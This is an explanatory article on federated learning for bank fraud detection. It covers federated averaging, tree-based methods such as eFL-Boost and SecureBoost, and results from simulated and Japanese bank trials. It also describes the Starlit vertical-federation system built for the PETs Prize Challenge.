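# Federated learning for fraud detection and its security against poisoning and inference attacks

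## What is federated learning, and why do banks want it for catching fraud?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold. The parties keep their data on their own systems and exchange only model updates, the numbers that describe how training has changed the model. In fraud detection, the parties are mostly banks, the data are records of payments and accounts, and the model scores each payment or account by how likely it is to be fraudulent.

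Banks are interested in federated learning because fraud crosses from one bank to another. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body of the British financial industry, divides payment fraud into unauthorised and authorised fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's consent, usually with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, for instance by posing as an investment firm. Card fraud cost £594.9 million in 2025 across 3.78 million cases, an average of £158 each. Authorised scams cost £576.4 million across 248,070 cases, an average of about £2,300. The losses also fall on different people. British banks refund almost all card cases, whereas the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of the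 losses on fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of scams.

To hide stolen money, criminals often send it first to a money mule, a person whose account receives the funds and passes them on, and then through accounts at other banks. UK Finance's intelligence unit counted 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025. The victim's bank sees a long-standing customer make an unusual payment, the mule's bank sees a new account fill and empty, and a third bank may see only an incoming transfer. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint study by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, found that most efforts to prevent financial crime still happen inside single institutions. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* cites the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, as saying that almost all large laundering schemes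 cross borders and business sectors.

Archer and Szocs write in *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* that criminals also move from institutions that tighten their controls to smaller banks and fintechs with weaker ones. Both work for Jaywing, a firm that builds fraud models, and they give no figures. If they are right, the first bank hit by a new fraud has examples of it that the next bank lacks.

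The simplest remedy would be to pool everyone's records in one place. Jaywing ran a scheme of this sort from 2004, in which major banks shared data on fraudulent applications, but pooling is hard to extend to all payments. *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), written by CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, with the US standards institute NIST, explains that an intruder or a dishonest owner of the central server could leak or misuse the records, and that privacy law may forbid transferring them at all. With federated learning, banks share model updates instead of records.

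### One round of training

The name comes from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, presented at a conference in 2017, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. Their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, is still the standard rule and the usual baseline for newer ones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split a round of training into five steps, which look like this among banks:

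1. The server, the party that coordinates the training, picks the participants for the round. From millions of phones it draws a sample; with a handful of banks it can take them all.
2. The server sends each participant the current shared model.
3. Each bank trains that model on its own records. The model scores a batch of past payments, the training program compares the scores with what the payments turned out to be, and it moves every weight (every adjustable number in the model) a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The bank repeats this batch by batch, going through its records once or several times.
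4. Each bank sends its update to the server, which combines the updates.
5. The server makes the result the new shared model, and the next round begins.

FedAvg combines the banks' models by a weighted average. If bank *k* has *n*ₖ records, all the banks together have *n*, and *w*ₖ is the value of some weight after bank *k* has trained, then with *K* banks the new shared value is

*w*_new = (*n*₁/*n*)·*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*w*₂ + … + (*n*_K/*n*)·*w*_K

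Suppose three banks have 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 payments, and a single model weight starts the round at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.40 at the large bank, 0.60 at the middle one and 1.20 at the small one. The server averages these values in proportion to each bank's number of payments: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.54. If the banks send the changes instead (−0.10, +0.10 and +0.70), the result is the same, since their weighted average is +0.04. An unweighted average would have given 0.73. Training changed the weight most at the small bank, perhaps because that bank has met a fraud that the others have not, but only a tenth of that change went into the average. The server does the same for every weight in the model, and even a small fraud network has more than 2,500 of them.

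When each bank takes just one training step on all of its data, the weighted average of their models equals one step of ordinary training on the pooled records. Taking many local steps before each exchange saves a great deal of communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many rounds. But it breaks that equality, so it is not obvious that averaging should still work. They tested averaging with two networks that each learned to read handwritten digits from a separate set of 600 images. The average was bad when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Each round therefore begins with every bank receiving the same model.

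FedAvg also needs a model whose weights can be meaningfully averaged, such as a neural network. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which produced one of the best detectors in Project Hertha, do not meet this requirement, so a federation that wants to use them needs another method of combining what its members have learned.

### Banks and phones, rows and columns

Federations of banks are smaller than federations of phones and also work differently. Federated learning usually involves fewer than a hundred participants when they are organisations and up to millions when they are devices (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). In the phone setting, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server calls on perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round, at least 5% of them drop out, and a given phone will probably take part only once. Banks are almost always reachable, the server can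 identify each one, and all of them can join every round. They may also be competitors, and a bank that contributes a lot may resent sharing the same model with one that contributes little. Finance has its own version of the phone setting, in which payment terminals or banking apps do the training (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025, *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security*), but joint fraud detection among institutions involves few participants. One of five equal banks supplies 20% of every average, while one of a thousand equal phones supplies 0.1%. A single bank's data or misconduct can therefore affect the shared model more than a single phone's.

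Federations also differ in how the data are divided. Suppose a customer of Bank A sends £2,400 to an account at Bank B. Bank A knows that the customer has never paid this account before and rarely sends more than £200. Bank B knows that the receiving account is nine days old. The operator of the payment network knows neither fact. It sees the time, amount and purpose of the payment and a pseudonym for each side, the same fields that Project Hertha gave its simulated operator. From these it can tell that eleven other people, at several banks, have paid the same account this week.

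In a horizontal federation, the participants hold the same kinds of facts about different customers. Bank A and Bank B each have a table of their own customers' outgoing payments, with the same columns, and training works roughly as if the two tables were stacked. FedAvg fits this arrangement. In a vertical federation, the participants hold different facts about the same customers or payments. Bank A, Bank B and the network operator would each contribute some columns to the row for the £2,400 payment. They must first match their records, and during training they typically exchange intermediate results instead of whole sets of weights.

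This choice determines which frauds the detector can catch. A horizontally trained model learns from frauds at other banks, but it scores the £2,400 payment using only Bank A's columns, which don't show that the receiving account is nine days old. Detecting a scheme that is apparent only when data from both ends of a payment are compared requires a vertical federation or some other exchange of information.

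### Data that differ from bank to bank

The amount and type of fraud vary between banks. One bank may suffer several times as much fraud as another, and one may see mostly stolen cards while another sees investment scams. Banks also differ in size, and a private bank moves larger sums than a high-street bank. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or "non-IID", short for not independent and identically distributed. Avent and colleagues separate these cases because they call for different remedies. One shared model can in principle serve every bank if their customers differ but the same payment would count as fraud at any of them. But if one bank labels a dispute over undelivered goods as a scam and another labels it as a quarrel between buyer and seller, no single model can be right for both, and each bank may need its own adapted version.

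FedAvg can work less well when banks' data differ, because each local training step moves a bank's copy of the model further towards that bank's own data, and the average of these copies may not suit any bank well. The size of the problem depends on how much the banks differ. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA, three large banks and a security firm, simulated five banks in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026). Each bank had 200,000 synthetic payments, of which between 995 and 1,196 were fraudulent. The average payment ranged from about $25,000 at one bank to $1.77 million at another, and every bank had its own mix of fraud types. Plain FedAvg did about as well as two more elaborate rules, and came close to a model trained on the pooled data. The team recommends FedAvg as the default when heterogeneity is moderate, and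 suggests considering alternatives when fraud types vary a lot or some banks have far more data than others.

However, their five banks were all the same size and the fraud types were cleanly divided among them, which would not be true of real banks. Avent and colleagues observed that most experiments likewise create heterogeneity artificially, by splitting one existing dataset by label, and that how real datasets differ between parties was still an open question.

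### Scoring a detector of rare events

Fraud is rare. In the European Economic Area, it made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, or €2 in every €100,000, according to the European Banking Authority. In Project Hertha's synthetic data, 0.04% of transactions were illicit. Roth and colleagues' simulated banks had higher rates, of 0.5 to 0.6%.

Rarity makes accuracy, the share of payments that a detector classifies correctly, close to useless. With 1,000 frauds among 200,000 payments, a detector that never flags anything is right 199,000 times and scores 99.5%. Compare a detector with these results (the counts are invented):

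| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 800 | 198,200 | 199,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 198,400 | 200,000 |

It catches four in five frauds. Its accuracy is also 99.5%, because its 800 false alarms and 200 missed frauds add up to the same 1,000 errors.

Precision and recall distinguish the two detectors. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 800 / 1,600 = 0.50. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot get a good score by flagging every payment or only the one it rates most likely to be fraud. However, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight and ignores the sums involved, while a bank may care more about one £50,000 scam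 than about a hundred small card frauds.

An F1 score also depends on the fraud rate in the data used to measure it. At Hertha's rate of 0.04%, 200,000 payments contain 80 frauds. If the detector in the table still catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags the same share of legitimate payments, it finds 64 frauds and raises about 804 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.07 and F1 to 0.14, though the detector has not changed. A high score on data with plenty of fraud therefore doesn't show that a detector would score well where fraud is rare. Real alert systems tend to have low precision. Kennedy and colleagues cite an estimate that over 98% of money-laundering alerts are false, which is a precision below 0.02.

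All these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the bank flags a payment. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. In Project Hertha, when the model for the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of them were illicit. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of all illicit ones, its precision fell to 27%. The AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold, summarises the detector without fixing a threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks payments at random scores about the fraud rate, 0.005 in the example above. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this area average precision, and its industry contacts regarded anything above 0.30 as high for such a task.

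A fraud detector can be a classifier, which trains on payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, or an anomaly detector, which learns what normal behaviour looks like without fraud labels and flags departures from it. In Project Hertha, supervised models (those trained on labels) using the payment system's data found 39% of illicit accounts, while unsupervised models flagging the same number of accounts found 6%. The gap was still 31% to 5% on laundering patterns absent from the training data, where anomaly detectors might be expected to do better. Plenty of unusual behaviour is innocent, and more than nine in ten of the unsupervised models' alerts were false. These results come from simulated crime, but they suggest that confirmed fraud cases are the most valuable thing a bank can bring to a federation. However, UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes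 take years to realise what has happened, and until then the bank's records show those payments as legitimate. The terms are also used loosely. For example, Roth and colleagues describe their work as anomaly detection, but their network is a classifier trained on labels.

### Who could do harm

Keeping records at each bank removes the central data store, the most obvious target, but it does not make the training private or safe. McMahan and colleagues noted that an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. In a simple text model, for example, the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. CDEI distinguishes attacks on the updates from attacks on the finished model, which also reflects its training data. Attackers can also corrupt the training with false data or false updates, so that the shared model lets fraud through or stops working. Four kinds of party could try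 to extract data, corrupt the model, or both.

| Party | What it sees | Learning private data | Corrupting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Each bank's updates, unless encryption hides them | From a single bank's update | By tampering with the combination |
| Participating bank | The shared model in every round | From how the shared model changes | By sending false updates or training on false records |
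| Outside fraudster | Whether a payment goes through | Little, from the outcomes of payments | By making payments that banks will later train on |
| User of the finished model | Its scores, or its weights | From the scores or weights | No direct way, having no part in the training |

Any of these parties may be honest-but-curious, which means it follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious party also breaks the protocol. Parties may also collude, as when a server works with one of the banks. In a federation of companies, Avent and colleagues expect the other participants to be a more important threat than outsiders, because often only the participants receive the finished model. Roth and colleagues assumed that all five of their banks behaved honestly and did not test what would happen if one didn't.

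## Does joint training catch more fraud than training alone?

To measure what joint training adds, researchers compare a federated model with a local model, trained on one bank's records, and a pooled model, trained on all the banks' records together. The comparison with the pooled model shows how much a federation loses by keeping the records apart. The gain from cooperating is the difference between the local and federated scores, so it depends on both how weak the local models are and how good the shared one is. In a simulation, researchers can affect this gain because they decide what data the local models lack.

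### Five simulated banks

In a March 2026 study, Roth and colleagues found a large gain from federated training. The mean F1 was 0.643 for local training, 0.903 for FedAvg and 0.925 for pooled data, so FedAvg closed about 92% of the gap between training alone and pooling data. The team included three banks, J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, but a program generated all the records and created the frauds by changing a few fields according to fixed rules.

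| Type of fraud | Normal record | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong location | The phone mast used for the payment is within a set range of the customer's address | It moved the mast outside that range |
| 2. New account, unusual amount | The account is at least 12 weeks old | It set the opening less than six hours before the payment and drew a new amount, at one bank averaging $750,000 instead of $150,000 |
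| 3. Dormant account | The account was active within the past week | It moved the last activity back by three to six months |
| 4. Unusual frequency | A current account has up to 500 events in 30 days, a savings account up to 50 | It raised the count to 525–2,000 or 75–2,000 |

Each bank's training data contained only some of these four types. The program also relabelled some frauds as legitimate to imitate errors in real records.

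Each bank used about 50 raw fields to calculate features such as the account's age in minutes, the time since it was last active and the distance between the customer and the phone mast. A small neural network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units used these features to classify records as fraudulent or legitimate. The local, federated and pooled versions had the same network, features and settings. In the federated version, each bank trained on all its records once per round for 20 rounds.

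Because fraud was so rare, the team trained the network with focal loss. A loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer:

loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ · ln *p*

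Suppose the model gives each of 199 legitimate payments a 99% probability of being legitimate, and one fraud only a 10% probability of being fraudulent. Under cross-entropy, the 199 easy payments have a combined loss of 2.0 and the missed fraud has a loss of 2.3, so nearly half of the total loss comes from payments that the model already classifies well. With focal loss and γ = 2, a common setting, the easy payments have a combined loss of 0.0002 and the missed fraud has a loss of 1.87, so the fraud accounts for almost all of the loss that training tries to reduce.

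The team also tried two variants of FedAvg designed to cope better with data that differs between banks. FedProx adds a penalty to each bank's training, (μ/2)·‖*w* − *w*_shared‖², which grows with the distance between the bank's weights and the shared weights it received, and so keeps the bank's copy from drifting far. In FedOpt, the server applies an optimiser to the banks' average change, for instance one that carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. FedProx scored 0.903 and FedOpt 0.905, against 0.903 for plain averaging. The team explains that the features had a similar structure at every bank, so the local copies did not drift enough for either variant to make a difference.

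Scores levelled off within three to five rounds and rose little after the tenth, and FedAvg had the steadiest curve of the three. A 100-round run, the baseline for the team's differential privacy tests, scored 0.920. An update for a network of this size is at most a few tens of kilobytes, so communication is hardly an obstacle.

After federated training, banks scored above 0.94 on fraud types that were absent from their own training data. For example, banks that had trained mainly on wrong-location fraud reached this level on new-account fraud. The team estimated that location features contributed most to the shared model's scores for wrong-location fraud, while account age and amount contributed most for new-account fraud. The pattern was much the same in the pooled model, so the shared model had apparently learned the rules behind the frauds.

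### How much of the gain is built in

The mean F1 is an average over all four fraud types at all five banks, so a type that a bank never saw in training counts as much as one it saw hundreds of times. A bank that matched the pooled model's 0.925 on three types and caught none of the fourth would average 0.69, and one that had seen only two types would average 0.46. The reported local mean of 0.643 lies between these values, which is consistent with local models that were about as good as the pooled model on frauds they had seen and missed nearly all the others. In that case, the gain would come almost entirely from the decision to withhold some types from each bank. Roth and colleagues largely agree, naming detection of unfamiliar types as the main driver of the improvement and the main practical value of a federation, ahead of better detection of known frauds.

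The simulated frauds were also easy to tell apart from normal payments once a model had seen examples. Normal accounts were at least 12 weeks old, while the accounts in new-account frauds were less than six hours old. Account age was one of the model's features. Dormant accounts were just as distinct. A bank with no examples could catch most of these frauds with a hand-written rule, and real banks have many such rules. The local score of 0.643 describes a bank that relies on its model alone, which is weaker than a real fraud department.

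The relabelled frauds have the opposite effect and lower every score. They look fraudulent in every field but count as legitimate, so even a perfect detector would raise false alarms on them. The pooled score of 0.925 may be close to the highest possible on these data, which would also leave little room for the federated and pooled models to differ.

The paper notes that its rule-based frauds leave out criminals who adapt, patterns that shift over time and cases where it is unclear whether a payment was fraudulent. It also lists the tidy division of the data and the assumption of honest participants as limitations. Before any live use, it recommends a pilot in shadow mode, in which the model scores real payments without affecting them. The study does show that averaging can carry a pattern from banks that have examples of it to banks that have none, almost as well as pooling the data would.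 A simulation cannot show how often real banks lack a pattern that their peers know. J.P. Morgan's *Project AIKYA* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with BNY, in which a shared model did as well as or better than each local one by combining their strengths.

### One public dataset, cut into pieces

Researchers without a partner bank often use a set of card payments published by the machine-learning group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB). It covers two days in September 2013 and contains 284,807 transactions by European cardholders, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. The payments and frauds are real, which is a considerable advantage over simulated ones. But to protect the cardholders, the group replaced every field except the time and the amount with 28 principal components, which are unnamed mixtures of the original fields. Nothing in the data identifies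 the bank, the merchant, the country or the kind of fraud.

Researchers simulate a federation by splitting this table into pieces and treating each piece as a bank. With ten equal pieces, each bank has about 28,500 payments and 49 frauds. If each bank sets aside a fifth of its data for testing, it has 39 frauds to train on and 10 to test on, so catching one more test fraud raises its recall by ten percentage points. Even the banks' combined test data contains only 98 frauds, so a one-point lead in recall means that a new method caught one more fraud.

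Splitting the ULB data into ten small slices also makes joint training look better. Each local model learns from 39 frauds and the federation from 394, and almost any detector improves with ten times as many examples. Real banks seldom have so few card frauds, so the gain measured on these slices is a poor guide to what a large card issuer would get from joining a federation. It may be more relevant to a very small bank, or to a type of fraud so new that each bank has only a few dozen cases.

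The pieces also do not differ in the way that banks do. A random split produces ten samples of the same two days of payments. Researchers can make the pieces uneven by giving one bank most of the frauds or most of the large amounts, but they cannot give stolen cards to one and investment scams to another, because the dataset does not label types of fraud and contains no scams in which the customer sends the money. Alhasawi, Almtrf and Asad (2025) report an F1 of 0.90 for their method, FedFraud, with strong differences between the simulated participants. They used the "Credit Card Fraud Detection" dataset, the title under which the ULB data circulate. The F1 in the NVIDIA study is almost the same, but the two are not comparable because fraud was about three times as common in the NVIDIA data, which by itself raises F1, and the frauds followed simple rules.

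### Federating decision trees

Many fraud teams prefer gradient-boosted decision trees to neural networks. A decision tree puts each payment through a series of tests, such as whether the account is less than ten days old, until the payment reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A payment's score is the sum of the numbers at the leaves it reaches.

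Averaging doesn't work for decision trees because two banks' trees may test different things at the same point. Bank A's tree may start with the age of the account and Bank B's with the transaction amount, and an average of ten days and £5,000 is meaningless. *組織間連合学習AIによる社会課題へのチャレンジ 銀行不正送金検知の取組み* (Ozawa, 2024) compares three ways around this problem in a horizontal federation.

In the simplest, the banks take turns to add trees that each has grown on its own data. This needs very little communication but performs poorly. A method called FederBoost has the banks grow every tree together from shared statistics. It performs as well as ordinary boosting, but the banks must communicate at every level of every tree, and where only a few payments reach a branch, the statistics can expose them. The third method, eFL-Boost, comes from Kobe University, where Ozawa works, and the National Institute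 of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese public research institute. It divides the work on each tree, in steps that Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *プライバシー保護連合学習技術 DeepProtect*, set out:

1. One bank, the builder, chooses the tests for the next tree using its own data and the shared model so far. It sends the tests to the other banks, without the numbers at the leaves. Another bank takes over as builder for the following tree, so that no single bank's data shape the whole model.
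2. Every bank runs its own payments through the tests. For each leaf, it adds up two quantities over the payments that arrive there: *G*, the slope of the loss, and *H*, its curvature.
3. The banks encrypt these sums and send them to the server, which adds them together without decrypting them.
4. The banks decrypt the totals and calculate the number at each leaf as *W* = −*G* / (*H* + λ), where λ is a small constant that prevents extreme values at leaves with few payments.

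With the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, a payment that the model currently scores at probability *p* adds *p* − 1 to *G* if it is fraudulent and *p* if it is legitimate. Both kinds add *p*(1 − *p*) to *H*. Suppose training has just begun, every payment has *p* = 0.5, and λ is 1. At one leaf, Bank A has 10 frauds and 30 legitimate payments, which gives *G* = 10 and *H* = 10. Training alone, it would set the leaf to −10/11 = −0.91, lowering the fraud score of such payments. Bank B has 50 frauds and 10 legitimate payments at the same leaf, which gives *G* = −20 and *H* = 15. Together they have *G* = −10 and *H* = 25, so the leaf becomes 10/26 = +0.38. That corresponds to a fraud probability of 59%, close to the actual rate of 60% among their 100 payments.

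Once the builder has fixed the tests, the leaves get the same values as they would from pooled data. Only the choice of tests depends on one bank at a time. According to Ozawa, the method performs about as well as FederBoost.

Federated tree models also have problems when banks differ. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Gradient Boosting for Financial Fraud Detection*, compared four methods on a public banking dataset and on records of several kinds of bank fraud from South Korea's Financial Security Institute. FedXGBBagging consistently did best. In federated bagging, each bank usually grows its own tree in each round, and the server adds all the trees to the shared model. The methods generally did worse when some banks had much more data than others, and their performance became unstable when banks joined or left. They were also weak on localised frauds such as skimming, in which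 criminals copy cards at particular cash machines, perhaps because other banks have few examples to contribute. The team chose trees on the assumption that they beat neural networks on tabular fraud data, which the study did not set out to test. A Japanese trial compared both on the same banks' records.

### Tests on real bank records

NICT and Kobe University have run several trials with real records from Japanese banks. Kanamori, Abe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Detecting Fraudulent Financial Transactions in Japanese Banks*, describe one with five banks, and knew of no earlier federated system that had used real transaction data from several financial institutions. It used DeepProtect, NICT's method for training a neural network on encrypted updates. The shared model found fraudulent payments that a single bank's model had missed. Two of the banks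 took part in the test on victims' payments, and Le and colleagues give an example of the detection rates:

| Alerts per day | Frauds caught, local model | Frauds caught, federated model |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 400 | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| 600 | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| 900 | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The comparison is fair because both models give the bank's investigators the same amount of work. The federated model caught more fraud, but the gain was far smaller than in the simulation and nearly disappeared at both ends of the table. All eight percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 frauds. If the test set was that size, the federated model caught between one and nine more frauds than the local one.

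Four banks took part in a second test to find accounts that criminals were using. The researchers combined each bank's local model with the federated one. In the charted example, the local model found 78.9% of the accounts, corresponding to 15 out of 19, whether it raised two, four or six alerts a week. The combined model found 84.2%, 89.4% and 94.7%, corresponding to 16, 17 and 18 accounts. It also flagged accounts about 20 to 50 weeks before the bank froze them, which could matter more to a bank than finding three extra accounts.

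Joint training can also make detection worse. NICT's press release *プライバシー保護連合学習技術「DeepProtect」を活用した銀行の不正口座検知の実証実験を実施し、検知精度向上を確認* (June 2025) covers a trial with Resona Bank and three other banks. The model that the four banks trained together was less accurate overall than the models they had trained alone. The researchers attribute this partly to the banks defining and formatting their data differently and having very few usable fields in common. Ozawa gives an example with eight fields at four banks. One bank cannot supply the age of the account, the customer's nationality, the time of a transaction or its distance from the account's home location, and another does not separate people from companies. Only the customer's age and the amounts paid in and out remain. A local model can use every field its bank records, so joint training improves detection only if its benefits outweigh the loss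 of the fields that the banks don't share.

The researchers recovered the loss by combining nine models, with one from each bank, one from all four together and one from each possible group of three. A group of three can use any field that its members share, even if the fourth bank lacks it. Precision then rose by up to about 10 percentage points over the local models, and recall exceeded 95% in some cases. Some of this improvement may have come simply from combining models, since several together often beat one even without new data. A fairer comparison would have used a combination of local models. The banks also reviewed accounts that their existing rules had missed and only the federated approach had flagged, and they judged some of them suspicious.

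A month later, NICT's *プライバシー保護連合学習技術「DeepProtect」「eFL-Boost」を活用した不正送金検知の実証実験を実施し、再現率向上を確認* (2025) reported a trial comparing trees with neural networks, in which Chiba Bank, Chugoku Bank and Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Bank trained both DeepProtect and eFL-Boost to find fraudulent accounts. With both methods, federated training raised recall by about 18 points on average over local training, and recall reached roughly 89% or more at every bank. That is the largest gain in the Japanese trials, but NICT doesn't report the corresponding precision, and a model can raise recall simply by flagging more accounts. All three banks had taken part in the earlier five-bank trial, so their records may also have been easier to match than those of Resona and its partners.

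In these results, neither neural networks nor tree models clearly gain more from a federation. The institute recommends neural networks for large datasets and complex patterns, and trees where data are scarce, some fields are not numbers, or investigators need to see which features produced an alert.

These trials tested detection more than daily operation. In the trial with Resona, the banks removed customers' identities from the records they gave the researchers, and according to Ozawa's outline of the project, the data and the computers were at NICT. Training across the banks' own systems would add difficulties that don't arise on a shared research server.

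A joint model in South Korea had a larger reported gain. Three internet-only banks and the Financial Security Institute built it to detect voice phishing, in which criminals phone victims and persuade them to send money. The Asia Business Daily reported in June 2026 that its detection accuracy was up to 205% better than that of the individual models, or about three times as high. If accuracy here means the share of frauds caught, the bank with the largest gain had been catching less than a third of them on its own.

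## How can a payment network and its banks train together when each holds different facts?

The Japanese banks could average their models because each had the same kind of table about its own customers. A payment network and its banks form a vertical federation, in which the network holds the payments and the banks hold account data, including private flags on customers they suspect. Their models can't be averaged, because the network's weight for payment amount has no counterpart in a bank's model, which might use account age instead. The parties have to combine what they know about the same payment without the network learning which customers the banks suspect.

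### The prize challenge

In July 2022, the British and American governments launched a competition on this problem and on forecasting infections in a pandemic. The prizes totaled $1.6 million, according to NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*. Teams wrote concept papers, then built working systems, which independent red teams attacked (a later section on encryption covers the attacks). In the financial crime track, teams had to train a model to help Swift, the messaging network for international bank payments, spot anomalous payments.

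Swift supplied two synthetic datasets with about 4 million rows in total. DrivenData's official data page, *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, lists their fields. The first covers about a month of payments among 50 institutions. Each row has the names, addresses and account numbers of the payer and payee, the amounts and currencies, the time, and a label for whether the payment is anomalous. A payment that passes through intermediary banks takes up several rows, so a system has to find the first and last banks in the chain to know which banks hold the two accounts. The second represents the banks' records. For each account, it has a name, an address and a flag, such as "account recently opened", "account under monitoring" or "account frozen".

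The organisers gave the payment data to one party and divided the account data among up to ten others. The federation was therefore vertical between Swift and the banks, and horizontal among the banks. Each system had to give every payment in a test period an anomaly score, and the organisers measured the AUPRC of these scores. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* explains that the organisers compared each federated model with one trained on pooled data and also assessed its privacy and efficiency, so a high AUPRC was not enough on its own.

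The data are better for comparing ways to combine information than for estimating how much crime a detector would catch. Swift drew the values from normal and uniform distributions and did not reproduce any statistical property of its real traffic. The labels mark unusual payments, such as those with an unexpected currency or pair of banks, rather than confirmed crimes. The task also assumed that Swift already had the labels. Victims usually report fraud to their bank, so a real network would first have to get the labels from its members.

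### One payment through Starlit

Two teams shared first prize in the British financial crime track: a University of Cambridge team and a joint team from the data-privacy firm Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes the joint team's system. The system adds a flag collector, a third party that gathers the banks' information about each payment without knowing who the customers are.

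Take the £2,400 payment from a customer of Bank A to a nine-day-old account at Bank B. Suppose that Bank B has flagged the account as recently opened, and that the payee's address in the payment message differs from the one in Bank B's records. Starlit handles the payment as follows:

1. The network and each bank compare customer details using private set intersection, a protocol that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the others. Each entry is a single string containing an account number, name, street and city. Bank A finds that its customer's details match and records a 1. Bank B finds no match for the payee and records a 0.
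2. The network gives the payment a random identifier, say 58213. It sends this to Bank A with the payer's account number and to Bank B with the payee's.
3. Each bank looks up its own flag for the account, which is 0 at Bank A and 1 at Bank B. The banks change some values at random to protect customers, and send them to the collector with the identifier.
4. The collector joins the two messages. If the banks changed nothing, row 58213 has the values 1 and 0 for matching details and 0 and 1 for flags. The collector does not know the amount, the customers' names or the label.
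5. The network and the collector train a model together on the network's columns and the collector's four.

For the first step, Starlit's protocol has the network scramble its strings with a secret key. The bank obtains scrambled versions of its own strings without revealing them or learning the key, and then looks for matches. Exchanging hashes, the codes that a public function calculates from each string, would not be safe because a bank could hash guessed names and addresses and look for matches. On a laptop, the protocol took less than a second for lists of 512 entries and about six minutes for lists of 524,288. The strings must match exactly, so "High St" and "High Street" would count as a discrepancy.

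### Growing trees on encrypted numbers

For the last step, Starlit uses SecureBoost, an existing method for growing gradient-boosted trees in a vertical federation. As in eFL-Boost, each payment contributes to two sums, the slope *G* and the curvature *H* of the loss. Only the network can calculate these contributions, because it has the labels. The contributions would reveal the labels if sent unencrypted, because an anomalous payment adds a negative number to *G* and a normal payment adds a positive one. So the network encrypts them in a way that lets the collector add them up without reading them.

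For each test that the tree might use, such as whether the receiving bank has flagged the account, the collector adds up the encrypted contributions on either side and returns the totals. The network decrypts them and compares the collector's tests with its own. Leaving out constants, the usual measure of a test's value is

gain = *G*₁²/(*H*₁ + λ) + *G*₂²/(*H*₂ + λ) − *G*²/(*H* + λ)

where *G*₁ and *H*₁ are the totals on one side of the test, *G*₂ and *H*₂ are those on the other, and *G* and *H* are the totals for all the payments.

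Suppose there are 100 payments, of which 20 are anomalous. The model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, and λ is 1, so *G* = 30 and *H* = 25. The receiving banks have flagged the accounts in 20 of the payments, and 15 of those payments are anomalous. The flagged side has *G*₁ = −5 and *H*₁ = 5, the other side has *G*₂ = 35 and *H*₂ = 20, and the gain is 4.2 + 58.3 − 34.6 = 27.9. The network could instead test whether the amount is over £2,000. If 40 payments are over that amount and 12 of them are anomalous, the gain is only 5.8 + 30.3 − 34.6 = 1.5, so the tree tests the flag first.

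The collector keeps the details of this test. To score a new payment, the network works through the tree and asks the collector which branch to take whenever it reaches one of the collector's tests. The £2,400 payment goes to the flagged side, where the next test might be on its amount. SecureBoost does the same arithmetic as ordinary boosting, so the encryption makes it slower but no less accurate.

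### What the parties still learn

Starlit conceals the banks' records but not everything about them.

| Party | What it contributes | What it still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Payment details and labels | The size of each bank's dataset, and which payments fall on each side of the collector's tests |
| Bank | Matches and flags | Which of its customers appear in the network's data, the identifiers of their payments, and the size of the network's dataset |
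| Collector | Its help with the calculations | The altered flags for each identifier, and the number of payments between each pair of banks |

The network learns the most sensitive information. A test on a yes-or-no flag divides the payments into flagged and unflagged, so the network can work out many of the values that the collector holds. The banks therefore change some of those values beforehand. The collector may also be able to guess some labels, a risk covered in the section on inference attacks.

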